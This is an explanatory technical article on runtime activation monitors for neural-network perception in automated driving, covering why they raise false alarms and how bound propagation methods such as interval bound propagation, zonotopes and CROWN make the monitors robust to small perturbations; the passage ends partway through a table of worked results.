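# Provably robust activation monitors built with bound propagation

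## What is an activation monitor, and why does it raise false alarms?

An activation monitor is a runtime check on a trained neural network. While the network is working, the monitor reads the values in one of its hidden layers, compares them with the values that the training data produced there, and raises a warning if they fall outside. Researchers developed the technique mainly for perception, for instance for cars that find the lane and the vehicle ahead from camera images. (The same name now also covers probes on language-model agents, as in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which are a different technique.)

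A perception network needs such a check because it returns an answer for any image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer can be trusted. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the output was some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Nobody is there on the road to supply the right answers, so the check has to be indirect and test whether the input resembles the training data.

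### The conditions a system is built for

Engineers call the conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain, or ODD. For an automated car, these include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the light. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to detect when one of these conditions no longer holds, and lists light intensity among the conditions it must recognise. The vehicle must also bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. Light matters because, as Hawkins notes in *Defining the operating environment*, cameras may work poorly in bright, oblique sunlight.

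For a camera network, though, hardly anyone can write the ODD down in full. Cheng and colleagues admit in their tutorial that it exists mostly as the data set the engineers collected. An activation monitor therefore uses the training data as a stand-in for the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* because an image can lie well inside the ODD and still differ from everything in the training set.

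A false alarm is a warning on an input from the intended operating conditions. The detection rate is the share of inputs from outside those conditions that trigger a warning. Some researchers instead call a warning false when the network's answer was correct, wherever the input came from, so error rates from different papers are not always comparable.

### Layers, neurons and feature vectors

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, which for a camera is one long list of pixel values. Each later layer takes the list that its predecessor produced, and the last one gives the answer. With layers $g^1, \dots, g^n$ the network computes

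$$G(v) = g^n(\dots g^2(g^1(v)) \dots)$$

and cutting the chain after layer $k$ gives $G^k(v)$, the list of values at that layer.

Each entry in the list belongs to one neuron. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns $\max(0, x)$, so it replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights. The monitor is added after training, when the weights no longer change, so the same input always yields the same values.

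The values of the monitored neurons for one input form its feature vector. The monitor compares feature vectors rather than images because, according to Cheng (2020) in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, which introduced the robust monitor, a set of images has no compact description at the pixel level. A layer close to the output has far fewer values, and they represent higher-level features of the scene. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) explicitly states the underlying assumption that, at layers near the output, inputs of the same class produce similar values and inputs of different classes produce different ones. A monitor's warnings mean little if this assumption fails for the network it monitors.

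### The min-max monitor

The simplest monitor keeps two numbers for each neuron $j$, the lowest value $L_j$ and the highest value $U_j$ that occurred over the training data. To build it, one starts with $L_j = \infty$ and $U_j = -\infty$, runs every training input through the network once more, and replaces $L_j$ by $\min(L_j, v_j)$ and $U_j$ by $\max(U_j, v_j)$, where $v_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ for that input. In operation, an input $v_{op}$ triggers a warning if for at least one neuron

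$$G^k_j(v_{op}) < L_j \quad \text{or} \quad G^k_j(v_{op}) > U_j.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if even one neuron's value falls outside its stored interval. Together, these intervals form a box called the monitor's acceptance region, the set of feature vectors that raise no alarm.

Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the feature vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new input at (0.03, 0.35) passes, but one at (0.05, 0.35) triggers a warning.

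Boxes are crude but need little memory or computation. The monitor stores two numbers per neuron, however large the training set is, and makes at most two comparisons per neuron to test an input. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, considered more flexible shapes, such as general polyhedra, but kept boxes partly because they take less computation. The usual refinement is to use several boxes. Henzinger and colleagues sort each class's feature vectors into clusters and draw a box around each cluster, which leaves out some of the empty space that a single box would cover.

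### The Boolean pattern monitor

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each neuron to a single bit. Neuron $j$'s bit is 1 if its value $v_j$ exceeds a threshold $c_j$, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of zero, the bit records whether ReLU passes the neuron's sum through or sets it to zero. With forty monitored neurons, a feature vector becomes a forty-bit word. The monitor stores every word that occurred in training and raises a warning when an input's word is not among them.

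The monitor stores the set in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each lookup follows one branch per bit until it reaches "yes" or "no", and identical parts are stored only once. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron. Building the diagram is harder. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 bits, and Henzinger's group ran out of memory (8 GB) on a layer of 84 neurons, so for a wide layer the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the output.

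The original version keeps a separate set for each class, filled from the training images that the network classified correctly. It compares a new input with the set for its predicted class. Cheng's later formulation uses one set for the whole training data, so it also suits networks that are not classifiers.

The two monitors discard different information. A box doesn't record which values occur together, so in the example above it accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training input had both values high at once. A pattern set keeps the combinations but not the sizes of the values, so with a threshold of zero, a neuron value of 0.1 gives the same bit as a value of 100.

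### What a warning proves

Both monitors store a set that contains every feature vector the construction data produced. A plain monitor therefore never warns on an input used to build it, which Henzinger and colleagues state as their first proposition. When it warns on a new input, that input's feature vector lies outside the stored set, and no input used to build the monitor had those features.

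This guarantee holds by construction, whatever the distribution of the data. Cheng and colleagues call it a "sure guarantee" to contrast it with the "almost sure" claims of statistical learning. They expect it to make certification easier, because test data will probably differ from what a car meets on the road, and a probability estimated from test data may not hold there.

The guarantee is also modest. A warning does not prove that the network's answer is wrong or that anything unusual is in front of the camera. The absence of a warning proves even less, because an unfamiliar object can produce values that fall inside the box. The monitor is guaranteed not to warn only on the construction inputs themselves, so an image that differs from a training image by a barely visible change in brightness may still trigger a warning.

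### Why slight changes set it off

How often this matters shows in the first experiments with pattern monitors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built one on a 40-neuron layer of a digit classifier and ran the validation images through it, fresh images of the same kind as the training data. The monitor warned on 7.66% of them, while the network misclassified only 1.19%. On German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign alone that used a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, the warning rate was 32.92% against a misclassification rate of 3.27%. In both cases about nine warnings in ten fell on images that the network had classified correctly. (These figures are for the plain monitor; the same paper goes on to widen it by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits.)

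A calculation not taken from the paper makes the result less surprising. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion words, but the monitor can store at most 60,000, one for each training image in the digit data set. Most of the possible words never occur, because neurons depend on one another. But a slight change to an image can flip the bit of any neuron whose value is close to its threshold, and one flipped bit makes a different word, which may not be in the store.

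For the min-max monitor one can estimate the effect of finite sampling directly. Suppose $N$ training inputs and one new input are independent draws from the same source. For any one neuron, the new value is then the highest of the $N+1$ values with probability at most $1/(N+1)$, and the lowest with the same probability. Over $d$ neurons the chance of a warning is at most

$$\frac{2d}{N+1}.$$

With 40 neurons and 8,000 inputs, this comes to about 1%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. For example, a neuron behind a ReLU with a recorded minimum of zero can never fall below that minimum. More data lowers the limit. However, the calculation doesn't account for the network having been fitted to the training inputs, and it assumes that the new input comes from the same source as they did.

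Changes in lighting break the second assumption. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that training data cannot cover all real outdoor conditions, such as variations in lighting and weather. These variations change how an image looks but not what it means. If every pixel becomes brighter by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the sum inside a first-layer neuron changes by $\varepsilon$ times the total of its weights. When the weights mostly share a sign, many imperceptible changes add up to a noticeable one. Later layers may damp or amplify the shift. If it pushes one monitored neuron past its recorded minimum or maximum, or across its threshold so that the resulting word is not in the store, the monitor raises an alarm.

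Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false warnings by how far the feature vector falls outside the box. If it falls far outside, the network has processed the input in a way that never occurred in training, and the remedy is more training data. If it falls just outside, the box is too tight, and enlarging it would help. Small disturbances should mostly move the vector just outside the box, though a network that amplifies them strongly could move it far outside.

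### The race track

Cheng encountered the problem on a physical race track in a laboratory, where a network generated waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The monitor raised many false alarms while the vehicle was inside its ODD and nothing unusual was happening. The training data was good enough to build the perception unit, but it was a finite sample of the ODD, and its collection involved some randomness, such as tiny changes in lighting over the day. Enlarging the monitor with the validation data was not enough to fix this.

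Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate too high for autonomous driving. At that rate, a perception module that processes ten images a second, as in the 2023 tutorial's example, would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in bursts, since neighbouring frames look alike. Each one may require a cautious manoeuvre, and if the car treats it as a departure from the ODD, the European rules call for a stop.

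Cheng's remedy is to change what the monitor stores. For each training input $v$, Cheng considers every input whose coordinates each differ from those of $v$ by at most a chosen amount $\Delta$, the perturbation radius. For each monitored neuron, he computes a lower and an upper bound on the values these inputs could produce, and stores the interval between them instead of a single value. Any later input within $\Delta$ of a training input then passes without a warning, by construction, and the test used in operation does not change. The method also works if the perturbation is assumed to occur at a hidden layer before the monitored one. The extra work is all in building the monitor, which must account for infinitely many inputs around each training image without running them all through the network.

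## How does bound propagation find the activations a perturbed input can reach?

Sampling cannot find every activation that a perturbed input can reach. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image may move up or down by a fixed amount, there are $2^{784}$ ways to move every pixel by the full amount, and even a directed search can miss the worst perturbation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A standard attack took 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation the attack found. An exhaustive search then found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

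Guaranteeing that a monitor will stay silent requires an upper bound on how far a neuron's activation can move, but a search gives only a lower bound. Bound propagation computes an upper bound by passing a whole set of values through the network one layer at a time. Whenever the set's exact shape becomes too complicated, the method replaces it with a simpler set that contains it.

### What makes a bound sound

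For a training input $v$, the reachable set contains every feature vector that a permitted perturbation can produce:

$$R(v) = \{\, g^k(\dots g^{k_p+1}(\breve v)\dots) \;:\; |\breve v_i - G^{k_p}_i(v)| \le \Delta \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

Here $k_p$ is the perturbed layer, $k$ is the monitored layer, and $G^0(v)$ is the input. A computed set $S$ is sound if $R(v) \subseteq S$, meaning that it contains every reachable point. A sound set that also contains unreachable points is an over-approximation.

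*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing each operation of the network with a version that works on sets and whose output set must contain all the true outputs. If every operation meets this requirement, the whole chain does too, because each operation passes on a set containing every value the next one could receive.

Cheng stores two bounds, $l_j$ and $u_j$, for each monitored neuron, and any sound method can compute them. He names interval bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets as candidates, and his implementation used interval bound propagation.

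Sound bounds are easy to produce, since the interval from minus infinity to infinity is sound for every neuron. The methods differ in how far their bounds extend beyond the true range. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case they have to enumerate exponentially many cases.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval per neuron. The interval for neuron $i$ has centre $c_i$ and radius $r_i$, so the neuron's activation lies between $c_i - r_i$ and $c_i + r_i$. At the perturbed layer, each centre is the value that the training input produces, and every radius is $\Delta$.

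The weighted sums in a layer form an affine map, $Wx + b$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights and $b$ the list of constants. IBP computes the new centres and radii as

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. To see why, suppose input $i$ moves by at most $r_i$. Output $j$ then moves by at most $|W_{ji}|\,r_i$ on its account, and in the worst case the shifts from all the inputs push the same way. If the inputs really can take any combination of values in their intervals, this worst case occurs, so the new interval is exact.

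ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the end points of the interval $[l, u]$ gives the output interval $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. The same method works for any activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid. Gowal and colleagues use end points for activation functions but switch to centre and radius for affine layers, which reduces the affine step from four matrix multiplications to two. Propagating the bounds through the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

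The rule for affine maps also covers convolutional layers. A convolution is an affine map that computes a weighted sum at each position in the image, using the same small set of weights each time. One runs the convolution on the centres as usual, then on the radii with the absolute values of the weights and without the constants.

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's value using an average and a spread. These come from the current batch of images during training but are constant in operation, so the layer then only multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another. IBP multiplies the radius by the absolute value of the multiplier. This adds no looseness, because each output depends on a single input.

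### A worked example

Take a small invented network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two monitored neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$
$$m_1 = h_1 - h_2 + 0.1, \qquad m_2 = h_1 + h_2 - 0.9.$$

The training input is $a = (0.6, 0.2)$. The perturbation is applied at the input with radius $\Delta = 0.1$, so $x_1$ ranges over $[0.5, 0.7]$ and $x_2$ over $[0.1, 0.3]$. Without perturbation, $h_1 = 0.8$ and $h_2 = 0.4$, and the feature vector is $(m_1, m_2) = (0.5, 0.3)$.

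The exact ranges are easy to find by hand. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0.6, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. Substituting gives

$$m_1 = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 = 2x_2 + 0.1,$$
$$m_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) - 0.9 = 2x_1 - 0.9.$$

Hence $m_1$ ranges over $[0.3, 0.7]$ and $m_2$ over $[0.1, 0.5]$.

IBP starts with centres $(0.6, 0.2)$ and radii $(0.1, 0.1)$. All the weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so both radii become $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ around the centres 0.8 and 0.4. This gives $[0.6, 1.0]$ for $h_1$ and $[0.2, 0.6]$ for $h_2$, and ReLU changes neither. In the second layer both radii become $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ around the centres 0.5 and 0.3. The result is $[0.1, 0.9]$ for $m_1$ and $[-0.1, 0.7]$ for $m_2$.

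Both intervals are sound, but they are twice as wide as they should be. For $m_1$ to reach 0.9, $h_1$ would have to be 1.0 while $h_2$ is 0.2. But $h_1$ is 1.0 only at the input $(0.7, 0.3)$, where $h_2$ is 0.4. The separate intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are correct, but they don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

### Why the error grows from layer to layer

The permitted inputs form a square with sides of 0.2. The first layer rotates the square by 45 degrees and enlarges it, so the reachable pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ form a square standing on its corner. IBP encloses this square in an upright box, half of which is empty. The second layer then rotates the whole box, including the empty corners, and IBP encloses the result in a still larger box.

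Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki et al., 2019) illustrates it with a square that repeatedly turns by 45 degrees. Each turn makes the enclosing box $\sqrt{2}$ times wider, although the square stays the same size. The two layers of the example therefore make the intervals twice as wide as they should be. A chain of five such pairs, with every ReLU passing its input through, would make them 32 times too wide.

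Real networks don't consist of neat rotations. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, work out how bad the effect is in general. They begin with deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without activation functions. There the smallest possible box around the reachable set and the IBP box have the same centre, and their radii are

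$$\big|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,r.$$

Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values gives the smallest box, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. In the example, the input $x_1$ reaches $m_1$ through $h_1$ with weight 1 and through $h_2$ with weight −1, so the true total is 0, but IBP gives 2.

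Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the smallest box divided by that of the IBP box. The example has a tightness of $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. A tightness of 1 means that the IBP box is the smallest possible. Two layers have a tightness of 1 for every input box exactly when, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but it is restrictive. If both layers have $d$ neurons and no entry of the combined matrix is zero, one can choose only $2d-1$ of its $d^2$ signs freely.

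For a two-layer linear network with random, normally distributed weights and $d$ hidden neurons, they prove that the ratio of the average radii is

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $d$ this is close to $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$, so tightness falls with the square root of the width. A true weight from input to output is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, and such a sum grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. IBP adds up the absolute values, which grow like $d$. With 500 hidden neurons the tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP intervals are on average 18 times too wide. With two hidden neurons it is 0.79, which makes the invented example worse than a typical network of its size.

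Depth reduces tightness more. For $L$ layers with at least $d_{min}$ neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most $\tau(d_{min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. Six layers of width 500 would give at most $0.056^3$, or about 0.00018. Making the initial weights smaller doesn't help, because it shrinks both boxes equally. For two-layer ReLU networks, tightness is higher by a factor that approaches $\sqrt{2}$ as the width grows. Mao and colleagues formalised the proofs of all these results in the proof checker Lean.

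The theorems about width and depth apply to networks with random weights, whereas monitors are used on trained networks. Training alone seems to do little to tighten the bounds. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 on a four-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs altered by adversarial attacks. Networks trained with IBP bounds in the loss function reached 0.8 or more but were less accurate.

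These figures cover the whole network from input to output, whereas a monitor needs bounds only from layer $k_p$ to layer $k$. If the perturbation occurs in the layer directly before the monitored one, only one affine map and one ReLU separate them. The IBP interval for each neuron is then exact, so a more elaborate method would not improve a min-max monitor. The intervals start to become loose at the second layer, and they are loosest when the perturbation occurs at the pixels and the monitored layer is near the output.

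### Keeping track of shared inputs

A zonotope is a set in which every neuron's value is a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$, each ranging from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a list of such formulas with shared generators, where a generator is the list of multiples of one noise term. Two neurons that depend on the same input contain the same noise term, so its contributions can cancel when the two values are combined.

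In the example the inputs are $x_1 = 0.6 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.2 + 0.1\varepsilon_2$. The first layer gives

$$h_1 = 0.8 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 + 0.1\varepsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.4 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 - 0.1\varepsilon_2.$$

Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing. Subtracting and adding them gives

$$m_1 = 0.5 + 0.2\varepsilon_2, \qquad m_2 = 0.3 + 0.2\varepsilon_1.$$

The endpoints of each interval are the centre plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of the multiples. This gives $[0.3, 0.7]$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$, which are the exact ranges because zonotopes pass through affine layers without any loss.

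Linear symbolic bounds reach the same result by working backward through the network. The best-known method is CROWN, which is equivalent to DeepPoly. As LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, CROWN starts with the neuron of interest and replaces each hidden neuron in its formula with a linear expression in the layer before, until only the inputs remain. For $m_1$, substituting $x_1 + x_2$ for $h_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$ for $h_2$ leaves $2x_2 + 0.1$, as in the calculation by hand. CROWN inserts the intervals of the inputs only after these substitutions.

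Star sets are like zonotopes but can also include linear inequalities that rule out some combinations of the noise terms, so they can describe shapes that zonotopes cannot. With these inequalities, adding up absolute values no longer gives a neuron's range. Finding each end of the range requires solving a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

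### When the sign of a ReLU is undecided

The example was easy because both ReLUs were certain to pass their inputs through at the training input $a$. If a ReLU's input is certain to be negative, its output is zero. An input interval with $l < 0 < u$ is harder to handle because ReLU has a kink inside it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that a zonotope cannot represent this case exactly.

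The usual zonotope method encloses the kinked graph in a slanted parallelogram. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives its slope as $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. If $z$ is the input of the ReLU, its output becomes

$$\lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{new}, \qquad \mu = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda l,$$

with a new noise term for the position between the lower and upper edges. For an input between −1 and 1 the slope is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.25. Each undecided ReLU adds one noise term, so the description grows as the zonotope passes through the network.

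CROWN encloses the ReLU graph between two lines. The upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$, which is sound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Standard CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, while the refinement α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bounds. During the backward substitution, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line applies.

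A star set can use the smallest convex shape around the ReLU graph, which is the triangle between the upper line and ReLU's two straight pieces. It can also be split into two sets, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. This is exact, but $q$ undecided neurons can produce up to $2^q$ sets.

A second training input, $(0.4, 0.4)$, shows the difference. With the same radius, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second ReLU is undecided. The zonotope method has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.05$ and replaces the ReLU's output with

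$$h_2 = 0.05 + 0.05\varepsilon_1 - 0.05\varepsilon_2 + 0.05\varepsilon_3.$$

This leads to $m_1 = 0.85 + 0.05\varepsilon_1 + 0.15\varepsilon_2 - 0.05\varepsilon_3$, with the range $[0.6, 1.1]$. For the lower bound on $m_1$, CROWN uses the upper line $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$, because $h_2$ enters with a minus sign. The substitution gives $m_1 \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, which is smallest at $(0.3, 0.3)$, where it equals 0.6 again. The results for both training inputs are:

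| Method | $m_1$ around (0.6, 0.2) | $m_2$ around (0.6, 0.2) | $m_1$ around (0.4, 0.4) | $m_2$ around (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.1, 0.7] | [0.5, 1.1] | [−0.3, 0.3] |
| Zonotope | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.6, 1.1] | [−0.3, 0.2] |
| CROWN | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.6, 1.1] | [−0.3, 0.2] |
| Star set, triangle | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.6, 1.1] | [−0.3, 0.2] |
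| Star set, split | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.7, 1.1] | [−0.3, 0.1] |

The last row is exact. The zonotope, CROWN and the triangle agree here only because the network is so small.

More elaborate methods don't always give tighter bounds, either. If the monitor read $h_2$ itself around $(0.4, 0.4)$, the zonotope would give $[-0.1, 0.2]$, although a ReLU can't return a negative number. Standard CROWN would set $\alpha = 1$ and give a lower bound of −0.2. IBP gives the exact interval, $[0, 0.2]$, and α-CROWN can reach it by lowering $\alpha$ to 0. Since each method is sound, one can run several and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

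Each undecided ReLU loosens the bounds in later layers, so their effect depends on how many there are. Mao and colleagues put the share of undecided ReLUs at around 1% for the networks and perturbation sizes common in robust training research. A larger perturbation radius leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### What each method costs for one input

IBP passes two lists of numbers through the network, the centres and the radii. A zonotope needs one list for the centre and one for each noise term. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image has a separate perturbation, the zonotope starts with 785 lists, and each undecided ReLU adds one more. If the perturbation is instead at a hidden layer of 84 neurons, the zonotope starts with 85.

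The amount of computation CROWN needs depends on how many neurons it bounds. For forty monitored neurons, the backward pass carries forty rows of coefficients. But the lines at each undecided ReLU depend on an interval for that ReLU's input, and a looser interval gives looser lines. Luna, LeCates and Wu's tool, therefore computes initial intervals with IBP and tightens them with extra backward passes from the intermediate layers before the final pass. A variant, CROWN-IBP, skips the extra passes, which reduces computation but gives looser bounds. α-CROWN repeats the entire analysis at every optimisation step, with separate rounds for the lower and upper bounds.

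Finding a neuron's range with star sets takes up to two linear programs, and splitting multiplies the number of sets. NNV, a tool based on star sets, therefore starts with a coarse approximation and computes exact sets only if the approximation is inconclusive.

### What current tools can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the regular track. In a typical problem, the tool receives a network, an image and a perturbation radius, and must either prove that no change within that radius alters the network's answer or find one that does.

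The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear symbolic bounds and settled 3,164 of the problems. Vibecheck, which combines linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, came third, and NNV came fifth.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million in the image classifier VGG-16. They included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks as well as small vision transformers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a much smaller version of the object detector YOLO. On traffic-sign networks whose weights are restricted to 1 and −1, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

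Bound propagation works less well for monitors than these successes suggest. When a single round gives bounds too loose to settle a problem, the leading tools split the problem into cases, for instance by fixing the sign of an undecided ReLU's input, and bound each case separately until the proof succeeds or time runs out. A monitor has no property to prove, so there is no clear point at which to stop refining the bounds. It needs an interval for every monitored neuron around every training input, and must use whatever bounds the method produces.

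SuperSimple is a better guide. This deliberately simple entry runs CROWN and α-CROWN once each and never splits. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the best tool. On small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, whose properties cover large regions of the input space, it proved 54 of 139. It proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could handle.

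The entry closest to IBP was Agate, which combined basic IBP with splitting of the input region. It proved 85 of the 139 collision-avoidance properties, where the networks have only five inputs, but none of the properties for the malware classifiers, which have about 4,000 inputs. Agate was unfinished and had known bugs, so IBP may not fully explain the failures, but the results fit what Mao and colleagues found about tightness.

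Luna is closer to what a monitor needs because it bounds each output neuron separately when the user specifies no property. To build a monitor, one would cut the network after the monitored layer and treat that layer as the output. LeCates and Wu ran α-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps on eleven sets of problems from the 2025 competition, with networks of up to 67 million parameters. Luna finished every problem on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, with average times between 2.3 and 14.5 seconds. On 40 processor cores, the smallest networks took about half a second, faster than on the graphics processor, but 30 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems exceeded the 300-second limit. Like most such tools, Luna is sound only up to floating-point rounding.

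Building a robust monitor requires bounds for every training image. Luna took 13.3 seconds per problem for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, on the graphics processor. At that rate, the data set's 50,000 training images would take nearly eight days. Plain CROWN would be much faster because it skips the optimisation steps, and dividing the images among several processors would also save time. IBP would take only about as much computation as two ordinary passes over the training data.

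## How are the reachable sets built into the monitor?

Cheng builds a robust monitor in a single loop over the training data. For each training input, the loop computes bounds on the monitored neurons, converts them into the form the monitor stores (intervals or bit patterns), and merges the result into the monitor. The same loop builds a plain monitor if it uses recorded values instead of bounds.

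### Choosing the layers and the radius

Someone has to choose the monitored layer $k$, the perturbed layer $k_p$ and the perturbation radius $\Delta$ before the loop starts. The perturbed layer must come before the monitored one, so $0 \le k_p < k$. Cheng gives no rule for choosing these three values.

In the digit classifier that Cheng and colleagues used in 2018, the choice of which layer to perturb affects both how tight the bounds are and what $\Delta$ means. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling (which keeps the largest value in every small patch), and then fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons. The monitor watches the 40-neuron layer. If the perturbation is applied to the pixels, $\Delta$ is a change in brightness, which an engineer can relate to lighting, but the bounds must pass through six layers of weights. If it is applied to the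 80-neuron layer, directly before the monitored one, the IBP intervals are exact, but $\Delta$ is a change in the outputs of hidden neurons, which has no obvious physical meaning. The same $\Delta$ also applies to all 80 neurons, so it may be huge for a neuron whose values stay below 0.1 and negligible for one whose values reach 50.

The bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ must then hold however the $d_{k_p}$ values in layer $k_p$ shift, as long as none shifts by more than $\Delta$. (Cheng's printed definition numbers the shifts from 1 to $k_p$, the layer's position, where it means $d_{k_p}$, the layer's width. Taken literally, it would allow no perturbation of the input at all, because there $k_p = 0$.)

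### Stretching the box

The min-max monitor again starts with $L_j = \infty$ and $U_j = -\infty$. For each training input, the loop sets

$$L_j \leftarrow \min(L_j, l_j), \qquad U_j \leftarrow \max(U_j, u_j).$$

The finished box contains the bounds of every training input. It still takes two numbers per neuron, whatever the radius.

A minimum or maximum doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so several machines can each process part of the data and combine their boxes at the end. An engineer can also add new training inputs later without starting again, but changing $\Delta$ or $k_p$ requires recomputing all the bounds.

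### Patterns with undecided bits

The Boolean pattern monitor needs a bit for each neuron, but the neuron now has an interval instead of a value. Cheng's rule is

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l_j > c_j, \\ 0 & \text{if } u_j \le c_j, \\ \text{–} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The dash marks an undecided bit, whose interval crosses the threshold. The bit could be 0 or 1, so the monitor must accept both. A pattern with $q$ undecided bits stands for $2^q$ words, and the loop adds all of them to the store.

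The intervals have to be converted to bits before they are merged. Suppose one training input gives the word 10 and another gives 01. Converting first stores only these two words. Merging first would leave both bits undecided, so the monitor would also accept 00 and 11.

Take the small network from the previous section, with the training input $a = (0.6, 0.2)$, the radius 0.1 and both thresholds at zero. The bounds computed there give these monitors:

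| Bounds used | Stored interval for $m_1$ | Stored interval for $m_2$ | Stored patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain monitor) | 0.5 only | 0.3 only | 11 |
| IBP | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.1, 0.7] | 11, 10 |
| Zonotope | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.5] | 11 |

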